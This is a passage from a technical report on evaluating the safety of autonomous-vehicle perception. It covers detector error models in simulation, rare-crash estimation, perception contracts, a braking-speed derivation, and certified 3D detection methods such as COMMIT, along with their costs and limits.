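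The Markov chain lets misses cluster. Suppose the software has a 98% chance of detecting an object that it detected a step earlier, but only an 18% chance of detecting one that it missed. In the long run it detects the object 90% of the time. Gaps in detection last 5.6 steps on average, and one in five lasts at least nine steps, which was enough for the tracker in the stopped-car example to lose the car. If the steps were independent, with the same 90% detection rate, only one gap in 100 million would last that long.

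Many cells contain few objects, so the fitting method pulls each cell's values towards those of its neighbours. A cell with no data takes its neighbours' average. A safety case should identify these cells, because interpolated and measured values look the same in the simulator. The labels are also half a second apart, so they provide little information about shorter gaps.

### Three sensor setups, three scenarios

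Piazzoni and colleagues fitted one model for a front camera, one for LiDAR, and one for camera, LiDAR and radar together. They ran each model 500 times in each of three scenarios on a straight road. In the first, a pedestrian steps out in front of the car after 400 m. In the second, the car comes up behind a vehicle travelling at 7 m/s. The third combines the two, so the vehicle ahead may hide the pedestrian. They considered a gap of less than 1 m as serious as a collision.

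| Scenario | Camera: runs with a gap under 1 m | LiDAR | Camera, LiDAR and radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian steps out | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

This was hard to predict from detection rates. The camera's detection rate straight ahead fell more slowly with distance than the rates of the other two setups. In the pedestrian scenario, the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other models did, but it placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that Apollo did not predict the collision. The 10 m matching limit probably explains part of the disagreement, because a 2 m limit would have counted many of those badly placed detections as misses and lowered recall.

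With the camera setup, the combined scenario was safer than the pedestrian-only scenario. Piazzoni and colleagues attribute this to Apollo driving more slowly with two possible obstacles in view. No per-frame score could have predicted this result, because it depends on the driving policy.

With no failures in 500 runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. That is far above the rate of one in 80 million encounters worked out earlier for a stopped car.

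Their 2020 study, which used handmade error models, shows two other ways in which detection rate can fail to reflect safety. When the car followed another vehicle, the share of runs without a collision stopped improving once the detection rate passed about 75%. In a jaywalking scenario, the software detected the pedestrian in every frame, so recall was 100%, but the tracker was made to lose its history at random and treat the person as a new object. As the chance of this approached 50%, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's velocity, did not predict that their paths would cross, and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this with the failures that led to a fatal crash of an experimental automated car in March 2018. With a pedestrian standing in the road, the car behaved unsafely even when perception was perfect, so the fault was in the driving policy.

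### How to tell whether the model is right

Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid if the car behaves with it as it would with the real perception system. Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) could check this directly in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* because their LiDAR was simulated. In the CARLA simulator, they drove a car behind a vehicle that suddenly changes lane and reveals a parked car. They ran this scenario with a real detector, PIXOR, and then repeated it with several substitutes for the detector.

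| What the planner received | Hardest braking, as a share of the maximum | Average distance from the car driven with PIXOR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIXOR's detections | 100% | 0 m |
| Neural error model | 100% | 0.4 m |
| Simple model of misses, with exact positions | 52% | 1.6 m |
| Random position and velocity errors, no misses | 38% | 4.9 m |
| The true objects | 9% | 4.9 m |

The model with random errors but no misses had position errors of about the right size, yet the car drove almost as it did with perfect perception. In this scenario, the car's driving depended on how late the detector found the parked car. A team that compared only the size of the position errors would have accepted the wrong model.

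Sadeghi and colleagues then tried a longer and more varied set of drives with CenterPoint, the detector in the Delft car.

| | CenterPoint | Neural error model | True objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |
| Average share of the route completed | 82% | 94% | 91% |

The error model looks excellent on the number of collisions but not on two other measures. The typical time between collisions was 50% longer than with the real detector, and the car completed more of its route. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the difference in route completion to false positives. CenterPoint sometimes reported street furniture as an obstacle, which disrupted the planner, while their model cannot produce an object that is not there. The car also had 23 collisions with perfect perception, so the planner alone caused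 a good share of the crashes.

This comparison validates the model only against a detector in a simulator. For a model fitted to real recordings, Piazzoni and colleagues say that proper validation would need physical tests. An easier but weaker check is whether the model's errors have the same size and distribution as the real ones. A team relying on this check should hold back whole encounters from the fitting, compare the lengths of detection gaps as well as the detection rate, and stage at least a few of the simulated scenarios on a test track. A large difference between simulation and track in when the car starts to brake would be a clear sign that the model is wrong.

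The model also has to suit the place where the car will drive. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) combines a probabilistic safety guarantee for the model with a check of that model in the deployment environment.

Some recent studies inject errors without fitting them to a particular detector. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a framework that inserts six types of false perception between the perception and control software, whatever sensors the car has. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) runs each simulated scenario twice, with and without errors in the perceived positions and speeds, which helps to separate perception failures from planning failures. The paper presents the injected errors as a stand-in for degraded perception, not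 a replacement for high-fidelity testing. Injection can show which errors the car cannot tolerate, but it does not measure how often the real detector makes them.

### Crashes too rare to simulate

Even a fast simulator cannot find very rare crashes by random sampling. If a detector misses 1% of frames independently and a crash requires 20 misses in a row, the crash has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰.

Importance sampling addresses this by making misses more common in the simulator and then weighting the results to correct for the change. If engineers raise the miss rate from 1% to 50%, misses occur 50 times too often, so a simulated crash with 20 misses must count for much less than one crash. Its weight includes a factor of 1/50 for every miss and 1.98 (0.99/0.50) for every detection.

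Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, applied this to a car following another at 70 km/h, 15 m behind, when the lead car brakes. They fitted an error model to a camera detector's results on about 37,500 labelled objects from KITTI. In 10,000 ordinary simulated runs, the car never crashed, which they defined as coming within 2 m of the lead car. Fixing the detection rate at 50% produced many crashes but a poor estimate of their probability, about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸, because those runs also included many misses at harmless distances, which made them extremely unlikely under the original model. Their adaptive method learned to lower the detection rate mainly at distances where failing to brake leads to a crash. More than half of its last 100 runs ended in a crash, and it estimated the crash probability at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

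That figure is a much better estimate for the error model than for the detector. The model samples each frame independently, given the other vehicle's type, position, rotation and visibility, so it cannot represent the unusual cars described earlier, which a detector persistently misses. If one car in a million were like that, the crash probability would be about 200 million times higher than the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy state that their method assumes a well-calibrated model, and they doubt that the KITTI labels capture everything that affects detection, such as weather and reflections. Reviewers should look for an independence assumption before accepting an extremely low crash probability.

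Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each fitted probability with an interval. Suppose a detector finds 90% of cars between 20 and 30 m, but 97% at the near end and 80% at the far end. A single value of 90% would be too optimistic for a car that spends most of its time near 30 m. The interval accounts for both this variation within a distance band and the uncertainty from limited data. A model-checking program then computes the lowest probability of safe driving that values within the intervals allow. They prove that the result is conservative with high probability and test the method on emergency braking in CARLA. They model the detector as responding only to the current state and noise, so engineers would still have to add the persistently missed car to the state.

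### Proving safety for every error within a bound

*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) objects that simulation tests one finished vehicle but gives engineers no formula relating perception, driving policy and performance. Set-based methods can supply one. They assume only that the perception error stays within a bound, then prove that the controller is safe for every error within that bound, without estimating how likely each error is.

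Such a bound is called a perception contract. Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, developed a forerunner, and Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, worked out the theory. In the version in Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, a contract assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates, and it has to meet two conditions:

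- Conformance: in every state and environment covered, the perception system's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the controller keeps the vehicle safe whichever estimate in M(x) it receives.

If both conditions hold, the vehicle is safe. The argument looks circular because conformance must hold in every state the vehicle can reach, and which states it can reach depends on the perception errors. Li and colleagues deal with this by first assuming a very large set of reachable states, then using it to prove a tighter bound.

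The acceptable error can vary with the state. A lane-keeping car can tolerate a larger error in the middle of its lane than at the edge. Astorga and colleagues give an example in which the vision software detects only two lanes on a three-lane road, so the car does not steer back towards the middle of its own lane. At low speed the car stays within its safety limits, and it would pass a test that checked only the outcome. The contract still rejects the estimate, because the same error would be unsafe at a higher speed.

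Engineers can prove correctness with standard tools, but Astorga and colleagues say that conformance can only be tested, because nobody can formally specify which camera images belong to a given true state. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) constructs a mathematical mapping from states to images, so that a proof can cover both perception and control. The paper demonstrates this approach on benchmark control problems, which are far simpler than driving on a street.

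Li and colleagues tested conformance for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. They wanted at least 90% of the estimates to fall inside the contract, with 99.9% confidence and a sampling margin of one percentage point. That required about 34,500 samples. They used 40,000, and 92.4% of the estimates fell inside, but the safety proof assumes that all of them do. In 30 further simulated landings, the aircraft once left the region that the proof had predicted. It always stayed within its safety limits, but 30 landings are too few to rule out a failure rate of almost 10%.

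The method was better at finding dangerous conditions. It removed lighting conditions from the approved range until the proof succeeded, and the aircraft broke its safety limits in eight of ten simulated landings under the removed conditions. One removed region had nearly normal ambient light, but glare from the sun made the runway too bright for the software to find its reference points. In ISO 21448 terms, this is a newly discovered triggering condition. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method to work out the range of light and snow in which a landing system remains stable, partly with Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. That range is close to what a manufacturer needs to justify the limits of an ODD.

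A car on the road has access only to the estimated state, not the true one. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2024) therefore reverses the contract. Its method takes the estimate and produces a set that contains the true value with high probability, so the controller can plan for the whole set. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also builds on perception contracts and likewise relies on data, not proof, for conformance.

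### A braking example

A simple case shows how a contract becomes a speed limit. A car drives at a constant speed v towards a stationary pedestrian and receives a frame every τ seconds. It starts braking when the detector reports the pedestrian at a distance of B or less, and it does not release the brakes until it has stopped. The contract has two parts:

- Every reported distance is within e of the true one.
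- The detector never misses more than m frames in a row.

Once the true distance is B − e or less, any detection makes the car brake, because the reported distance cannot be more than B. The first frame inside that limit may come up to vτ after the car has crossed it. If the detector misses m frames from then on, the car travels another mvτ. At the first detection, the true distance is therefore at least B − e − (m + 1)vτ. The car then needs its usual stopping distance, with delay t and deceleration a, plus a gap g at the end. It is safe if

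*vt + v²/(2a) + g ≤ B − e − (m + 1)vτ.*

Writing T for t + (m + 1)τ and solving for v gives the safe speed:

*v ≤ √(a²T² + 2a(B − e − g)) − aT.*

The table uses the earlier dry-road values (t = 0.5 s, a = 6 m/s², g = 4 m), ten frames per second and B = 34 m. Speeds are in km/h, rounded down.

| Longest run of missed frames, m | Safe speed if e = 0.5 m | Safe speed if e = 2 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
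| 0 | 56 | 54 |
| 4 | 49 | 47 |
| 9 | 42 | 41 |
| 19 | 32 | 31 |

At 50 km/h, one more missed frame reduces the distance left for braking as much as another 1.4 m of distance error. In this example, shortening the longest gap in detection therefore helps more than making the boxes more precise.

The result holds for every sequence of errors within the two limits, including the worst-timed one, so it needs no probabilities or assumption of independence. A contract like those Li and colleagues use depends only on the current state, so to include the limit on misses, engineers would add a counter of consecutive misses to the state. The example leaves out a great deal. The pedestrian does not move, nobody steps out at 20 m, and the car would brake just as hard for a false positive.

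### Taking e and m from certificates

A certificate could help show conformance, because it replaces sampling with proof for some frames. Suppose it guarantees that no change in the perturbation set can remove the pedestrian's box or move it more than a certain distance from the labelled one. Then e is the largest such distance over the certified frames, plus any error in the labels, and m is the longest run of uncertified frames in any encounter.

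Suppose an approach has 25 frames, of which 20 are certified with e = 0.5 m, so certified recall is 80%. If no two of the five uncertified frames are adjacent, m is 1 and the safe speed is 54 km/h. If all five are consecutive, m is 5 and the safe speed falls to 48 km/h, even though certified recall is unchanged.

In an uncertified frame, the detector can output anything, but under this braking rule the worst error has the same effect as a missed detection. A box reported too far away fails to trigger the brakes, just as a missing box would, and a box reported too close makes the car brake early. A miss is no longer the worst case if a tracker averages distances over several frames, because one badly placed box can then distort later estimates, even in certified frames.

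A larger difficulty is that m comes from recorded encounters, and a new encounter may contain a longer run. Recordings can only put an upper bound on how often longer runs occur, so the contract's hard limit becomes another pattern rate, as in ISCaP.

The car's driving also changes which frames occur. Suppose engineers measure m on recordings made at 50 km/h, calculate a safe speed of 48 km/h, and limit the car to that. After one second, the car is 56 cm behind its position in the recording, so its sweep is far outside a 10 cm ball around the recorded one. The certificates hold for the recorded sweeps, which the slower car never receives.

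Certificates that cover a range of distances would work better. If overlapping sets covered every distance from B − e down to the point where the car has to brake, the proof would hold at any speed, though only for that pedestrian in that pose and scene. A single uncertified stretch of u metres would use up at most u + vτ of road, however many frames it contained.

On a real street, the sets would also have to cover the car's position in its lane, its heading and its pitch. Hard braking tips the car's nose down, which changes the angle at which the LiDAR scans the road. If the planner can release the brakes when a pedestrian disappears from its list, detection has to keep working in frames captured during hard braking, and recordings of ordinary human driving contain very few of them.

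## What existing 3D certificates prove

The braking example requires certificates that cover a pedestrian at every distance where the car could still stop. COMMIT, the method of Huang and colleagues, provides the closest published certificate because it covers a continuous range of distances, but only for one simulated car 10 to 15 m ahead. Other certificates for point clouds mostly concern the simpler task of classifying an object already separated from its surroundings.

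### Certificates for single objects

A point-cloud classifier takes the points of one object and returns one label. Two early certified methods, PointGuard and PointCert, split the object into many smaller clouds, classify each and take a majority vote. An attacker who adds or deletes a few points can change only some of the votes, so a large majority survives. Moving every point slightly is harder to defend against because it affects every vote. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) addresses this with a method called FreqCert. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and breaks the shape down into frequencies, where low frequencies describe the overall form and high ones the fine detail. It then groups points by their dominant frequency, classifies each group and takes a vote. The certificate gives a distance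 ε, and the label stays the same as long as no point moves further than that. Zhou and colleagues tested FreqCert on ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, two collections of individual objects.

FreqCert's perturbation set has the same form as the one in the pedestrian template, where every LiDAR point moves by up to 2 cm. But FreqCert certifies a classifier's labels, and the classifier's input is assumed to contain the points of one object and nothing else. A detector has to find perhaps thirty points on a pedestrian in a sweep of 100,000 and place a box around them. Certifying the labels therefore addresses errors such as mistaking a pedestrian for a lamp post, but not missed pedestrians.

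### How COMMIT works

COMMIT applies to detectors that use a camera, a LiDAR or both. It takes medians over noisy copies of the input, as Chiang and colleagues do, but uses separate noise for each sensor and adds a way to cover large movements.

Pixel values and LiDAR coordinates have different units, so COMMIT adds noise of standard deviation σₓ to the image and σₚ to the point cloud. If the image changes by a Euclidean distance Mₓ and the point cloud by Mₚ, the total change relative to the noise is

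*r = √(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²).*

After the change, the median score is at least the Φ(−r) quantile of the original noisy copies' scores. If each input changes by half its noise level, r is 0.71 and Φ(−r) is 0.24, so the median stays at or above 0.8 if 76% of the original noisy copies score at least 0.8.

Large movements would make r far too big. Moving a car with 1,000 LiDAR points by 5 m changes the point cloud by 158 m in Euclidean distance, while moving it by 1 cm changes the cloud by only 0.32 m. COMMIT therefore splits the ranges of distance and rotation into cells of 1 cm and 0.1°. It certifies each cell from noisy copies made at one end of the cell, then takes the lowest bound over all the cells.

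For box overlap, the same theorem gives upper and lower limits on each of the seven numbers that define a box (three for the centre, three for the size and one for the heading). COMMIT divides the smallest volume that a box within these limits could share with the true box by the largest volume the two could cover together. The result is a cautious lower bound on the IoU, because it lets every number take its worst value at once.

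The proof also needs a partition assumption. COMMIT measures how much the input changes within a cell by comparing only the inputs at the cell's two ends. This assumes that in a small enough cell, no other pair of inputs differs by more. Huang and colleagues say the assumption is hard to prove. They support it with plots of randomly chosen pairs from six simulator locations, but the plots show distances between images, not between LiDAR sweeps.

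The assumption looks weaker for LiDAR. As a car turns, a beam that was grazing its edge can slip off and hit a wall 10 m behind it, so one point jumps by 10 m. If this jump appears between the two ends of the cell, r becomes very large and the certificate fails, as it should. But if the beam passes through a gap beside a wing mirror and hits the car again within the same cell, COMMIT does not detect the jump and may issue a false certificate. The distance Mₚ also requires both sweeps to have the same number of points, although a real LiDAR gets fewer returns from a car at 15 m than at 10 m. A reviewer should ask how the engineers paired the points.

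### What COMMIT certified

Huang and colleagues tested four detectors in the CARLA simulator, always with one car ahead to detect. In 62 scenarios the car turns by up to 30° either way, and in another 62 its distance varies from 10 to 15 m. The scenarios use 15 locations in one simulated town and three car colours, with or without buildings and pedestrians.

Each cell required 1,000 noisy copies, so a full rotation range of 600 cells took 600,000 detector runs per scenario. The certificates hold with 95% confidence per scenario, so an average of about three in 62 could be false. For box overlap, the 95% is not fully guaranteed, because the published pseudocode divides the permitted 5% error among the cells but not among the 14 limits on the box. Correcting this would probably change the results only slightly.

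In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of scenarios in which the confidence provably stays at 0.8 or more. The second is the share in which the IoU provably stays at 0.5 or more.

| Detector (sensors) | Turns up to 10° | Up to 20° | Up to 30° | Distance 10–11 m | 10–13 m | 10–15 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MonoCon (camera) | 76% / 0% | 76% / 0% | 76% / 0% | 65% / 42% | 52% / 0% | 27% / 0% |
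| SECOND (LiDAR) | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs (both) | 89% / 100% | 50% / 69% | 50% / 53% | 68% / 79% | 65% / 48% | 61% / 48% |
| FocalsConv (both) | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 55% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Before any smoothing or movement, all four detectors found the car in every scenario.

Certified recall requires both properties in the same scenario, but Huang and colleagues report them only separately. For CLOCs with turns up to 30°, 50% of scenarios have one property and 53% have the other, so the share with both could be from 3% to 50%. FocalsConv has the best detection figures under rotation, but its certified recall at an IoU of 0.5 is zero.

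Even a certified IoU of 0.5 is a loose guarantee for a car. A 4.5 m long box with the correct size and heading can be 1.5 m off along its length and still have an IoU of 0.5. COMMIT computes bounds on the box's centre as a step towards bounding the IoU, and these would be more useful to a planner that needs the position to within 50 cm.

Huang and colleagues also searched for the worst rotation or distance by trying finely spaced values, which helps show whether a low certified share is due to the proof or the detector. For FocalsConv at 10 to 12 m, only 5% was certified, but the search found no failure in 97% of the detections, so the proof was probably loose. Once the range reached 13 m, the search found a failure in every scenario, so no proof could have certified any of them.

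In this worst-case search, smoothing raised CLOCs' detection rate from 3% to 50% for turns up to 30°, but lowered it from 100% to 50% for turns up to 20°. A manufacturer who smooths a detector to obtain certificates may therefore make it worse at handling moderate changes.

### A well-placed box with a low score

For turns up to 20°, the certified share for SECOND, the LiDAR-only detector, was 100% for box overlap but 0% for detection. The smoothed detector kept placing the box well, but detection failed because its confidence fell below 0.8 at some angle in every scenario. The worst-case search also gave 0%, so the result was not due to a limitation of the proof.

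The certified detection rate depended on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the rate was 100% for turns up to 25° and 63% for turns up to 30°. When the distance varied, the rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.5 and 100% at 0.2.

A certificate computed at a confidence threshold of 0.5 does not help a planner that discards every box scoring below 0.8. The manufacturer could lower the planner's threshold to 0.5, but the car would react to more false positives, which COMMIT's tests do not count.

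The 100% for box overlap is in doubt because another table in the same paper gives 0% for the same detector and angles on 15 of the 62 scenarios. If all 62 had passed, those 15 would have passed too, so one of the tables is wrong. The two tables are consistent on detection, so the point about thresholds still holds.

### Later work on certified detection

More recent work on detection has dealt mainly with camera images. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) describes certified defences for object detection as still at an early stage. It limits how much each layer of a camera detector can amplify a change in its input, an approach known as Lipschitz-constrained design. On KITTI images, under an attack on the box positions, the constrained detector kept an average precision of 70%, compared with 28% for the standard version. Without an attack, it scored 77% and the standard version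 80%.

These are measurements, not certificates. Lébé and colleagues explain that guarantees are hard to obtain for a detector because it also has to calculate box positions and remove duplicate boxes, and because scoring depends on IoU. They did not constrain the part that calculates the boxes. They see the approach as a promising route to certified detectors.

Researchers have applied formal verification, which bounds a network's outputs by calculation instead of sampling, to detectors only on a small scale. *VerifIoU* (2024) bounds the IoU of a single box around a runway in camera images, and leaves the removal of duplicate boxes to future work. It also does not specify the distance or threshold at which the detection should be stable. For a car, that distance is the stopping distance.

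The detection benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses a cut-down YOLOv2 detector on colour images of 52 × 52 pixels. Each image has about 8,000 input values, whereas a LiDAR sweep of 100,000 points has 300,000 coordinates. A network passes if it still detects the right object above the threshold in at least one box, so the benchmark again places no limit on false positives.

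### From a simulated car to a real pedestrian

The table sets COMMIT's evidence beside the example requirement for a car at 50 km/h.

| | Pedestrian requirement | COMMIT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Road user | Adults and children | One car |
| Range | 27 to 34 m | 10 to 15 m, or a turning car ahead |
| Data | Frames that represent the ODD | Simulated scenes from one town |
| Objects to find | Every pedestrian within 8 m of the car's path | The car directly ahead |
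| False positives | A stated maximum per hour | Not tested |
| Perturbation set | Every LiDAR point moves by up to 2 cm | The car ahead turns or changes distance |

Smoothing suits large objects such as cars better than small ones such as pedestrians. COMMIT's noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 or 0.5, which is 25 or 50 cm if the LiDAR coordinates are in metres. A car several metres long should remain recognisable under that much noise, but a person half a metre wide would be badly blurred. Less noise would preserve the person's shape, but the certificate would cover only smaller changes.

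People also change shape as they walk, so one angle cannot describe their movement. Each extra parameter multiplies the number of cells. Covering COMMIT's full ranges of rotation and distance together would take 600 × 500 = 300,000 cells, or 300 million detector runs for one scenario. Adding the positions of an arm and a leg would make the calculation infeasible.

**Range.** With the LiDAR from the earlier example, the back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall gives about 490 returns at 15 m, and an adult at 34 m gives about 30 returns. COMMIT's distances barely exceed the 14 m that a car travelling at 30 km/h needs to stop on a dry road.

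The simulated scenes were much easier than real ones. All four detectors scored 100% average precision on Huang and colleagues' simulated test set. On real KITTI images and lidar sweeps of moderate difficulty, the same designs score 19% (MonoCon), 78% (SECOND), 81% (CLOCs) and 85% (FocalsConv).

To certify a rotation, COMMIT needs the data both sensors would record at every angle in the grid. A simulator can supply this, but a real recording shows the car at only one angle. To use real recordings, engineers would have to edit them or rebuild the scenes in a simulator, and then show that the result matches what the sensors would have recorded.

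**Several objects.** COMMIT's detection certificate uses the highest confidence of any vehicle box in the frame. This works when there is only one vehicle, but with two, the detector could miss the car ahead while an easily detected parked car kept the score high. The COMMIT paper calls the extension to several objects straightforward if each box is first matched to its object. In a crowd, engineers would have to match boxes to people in every noisy copy and divide the permitted error among all the people.

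COMMIT's certificates don't rule out false positives. Every COMMIT scenario contains a car, and the certificate requires the detector to report it, so a detector that reported a car everywhere would pass the detection test. Smoothing gives upper limits on scores as well as lower ones, so engineers could take frames of an empty lane and certify that the highest score of any box in the lane stays below the detection threshold.

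**Realistic perturbations.** COMMIT's rotations and movements are realistic, but they do not include ordinary sensor error. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, cite range accuracies of 3 cm and 5 cm for two commercial LiDARs. In their tests, randomly moving points by less than 2 cm changed the number of detected obstacles by up to 17.5%. That figure counts both new and lost detections, so it is not a drop in recall, but it does suggest that detectors respond to errors this small. The 2 cm in the template would be too little for either sensor.

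The number of points that move limits what a smoothing certificate can cover for this kind of error. If all 100,000 points in a sweep move by 2 cm, the Euclidean change is 6.3 m, or 25 times a noise level of 25 cm. With 1,000 noisy copies and 95% confidence, smoothing can certify a change of at most about 2.7 times the noise level. If only the 30 points on a pedestrian move, the change is 11 cm, which smoothing can certify if somewhat more than two-thirds of the noisy copies score above the threshold. But a real sensor makes errors on every point, so the safety case would also have to show that errors in the background do not affect the detection.

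Attack studies roughly indicate how much robustness there is to certify. If an attack makes a detector miss an object, no valid certificate can cover that change in that frame. *Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) tested six LiDAR detectors with increasingly severe changes that required no knowledge of the networks' internals. None of the detectors was robust beyond the mildest level, which moved random points in random directions.

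*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) compared two recent detectors with two older ones. The recent ones were more accurate on clean data but just as vulnerable to attack, so better benchmark scores don't indicate that a detector will be easier to certify. On nuScenes, most attacks degraded detection of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists more than detection of cars, though the pattern was less consistent on Waymo's data. When the attack moved points, detection of nearby objects was generally no more robust than detection of distant ones.

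### The cost of running a smoothed detector

Huang and colleagues accept that certification is slow, but they note that it takes place before deployment and describe smoothed detection after deployment as efficient. This is doubtful for a car, which has to smooth every sweep. At 10 sweeps a second and 1,000 noisy copies per sweep, the detector would have to run 10,000 times a second. If each run takes 50 ms, every second of driving requires 500 seconds of computing.

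Ordinary engineering will not close a gap this large. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a method that makes LiDAR detectors more robust to corrupted data and reduces their running time by an average of 14%.

The car could draw fewer noisy copies than the engineers used for the certificate, but then its median score might differ from the one they certified. If 60% of all possible noisy copies would score above the threshold, the true median is above it, but the median of 51 copies falls below it about 7% of the time. The safety case would have to add those misses to the ones the certificate allows.

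*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a proxy certificate. This is a test that needs little computation, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a cut-off. The paper calibrates the test on unlabelled examples and tries it on an image classifier for which ordinary smoothing needs 2,000 runs per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it.

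| Method | Runs per image | Share of images certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary smoothing | 2,000 | 70% |
| Proxy alone | 51 | 56% |
| Proxy first, then smoothing if the proxy rejects the image | 829 on average | 72% |

At ten frames a second, the proxy alone would still need 510 runs a second, mostly to choose the label.

In exchange, the proxy gives a weaker guarantee than an ordinary smoothing certificate, which applies to the particular input. The proxy's guarantee is an average over future inputs. In this experiment, it is that the proxy approves a changed prediction at most 5% of the time. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not hold separately for any one input, class or group. If wheelchair users appear in 1% of frames, the proxy could be wrong about every one of those frames and still meet the 5% limit. The calibration examples also have to come from the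 same distribution as the unperturbed inputs on the road, so a new city or season could invalidate the guarantee.

Lipschitz-constrained networks don't need the repeated runs, because their design limits how far the output can change. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) use one to label every pixel of a street image. They compute a certificate for a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image in under 0.1 s, about 600 times faster than smoothing. That would just fit between two LiDAR sweeps, but they used camera images and a data-centre processor. Extending the method to LiDAR detection would also require guarantees for the 3D boxes, the part that Lébé and colleagues left unconstrained.

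## Whether per-frame certificates can support a system-level claim

Certified recall cannot show whether a detector's uncertified frames are spread across many encounters or concentrated in a few. A team can find out by counting the uncertified frames in each encounter. These counts give an upper limit on how often missed frames create a hazard, but only if several assumptions hold.

### From certified frames to a bound on encounters

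In the stopped-car example, the approach lasts 55 frames and becomes dangerous if the detector misses the stopped car in at least 14 of them. The nominal frames are those the approaching car would receive if its LiDAR mount were rigid and every distance reading were exact. On a real road, vibration and sensor error change each nominal frame slightly, and this change is called the deviation.

Suppose engineers have labelled all 55 nominal frames and certified 46 of them. As long as every deviation stays inside the perturbation set, the detector finds the stopped car in those 46 frames, so it can miss at most nine. Write U for the number of uncertified frames in an encounter and m for the number of misses that makes it dangerous. A dangerous encounter must then have at least m uncertified frames, or at least one deviation outside the set, so

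*P(at least m misses) ≤ P(U ≥ m) + P(some deviation lies outside the set).*

The argument has five premises:

- Every certificate is true, and the car runs the detector that the certificates describe.
- The recorded encounters are a random sample of those the car will have.
- The team knows how often deviations leave the set.
- Fewer than m misses never cause a crash.
- The rest of the vehicle works as designed.

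Salay and colleagues explicitly assume the last premise in ISCaP. They add that engineers can relax it, for example by assuming a camera failure rate and including the resulting crashes in the claim.

The same reasoning works for any pattern in which an extra detection never makes the outcome worse. Under the three-in-five rule for pedestrians, a window fails if the detector misses at least three of its five frames, so the team would count windows with at least three uncertified frames. The reasoning would not work for a tracker that gets a worse velocity estimate from flickering detections than from none.

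### No independence between frames

Suppose vibration can raise or lower the LiDAR by up to 1 cm, and the detector misses the stopped car whenever the LiDAR is more than 0.9 cm too high. A team tests this by drawing a new random displacement for every frame and measures a miss rate of 5%. If the misses were independent, about four in ten million encounters would have 14 or more misses.

Suppose a bracket has slipped and holds the LiDAR 0.95 cm too high, and the detector misses the stopped car in all 55 frames. If one car in 1,000 in the fleet has a slipped bracket, the dangerous pattern occurs in about one encounter in 1,000, roughly 2,500 times the rate estimated from the test.

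Certification would have exposed the problem. The perturbation set includes a displacement of 0.95 cm, so no valid method could certify any of the 55 frames. Certified recall would be zero, although measured recall was 95%. If engineers then improved the detector until the frames could be certified, the certificates would hold for random vibration, a slipped bracket and an attacker who chose the worst displacement in every frame. They would hold regardless of how long a deviation lasts or how deviations in neighbouring frames are related. Average recall does not provide this guarantee, even when measured under realistic noise.

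This advantage depends on a guarantee for each frame. The faster proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues only limit the average rate of false approvals, for example to 5% of inputs. If each encounter lasts 55 frames, a 5% rate allows about 14 false approvals in one encounter out of every five. The 5% is also an average over the calibration sets the team might have drawn, so the rate for the set it actually drew can be higher.

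### When counting misses is better

If the recordings already contain every disturbance the car will meet, in the right proportions, the team can count the actual misses in each encounter instead of using certificates. The resulting bound will be at least as tight, because every miss is also an uncertified frame.

Suppose that none of 30,000 recorded encounters has 14 or more misses, but 90 of them have 14 or more uncertified frames. Counting misses gives an upper limit of about one dangerous encounter in 10,000, while counting uncertified frames gives about one in 280. The team would be accepting the higher limit to protect against changes that, on this assumption, never occur outside the recordings.

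Certificates are worth this drawback when conditions on the road will differ from those in the recordings in some bounded way. The fleet may have a new sensor mount, the LiDAR units may age, or a fault such as the slipped bracket may be too rare to appear in the recordings.

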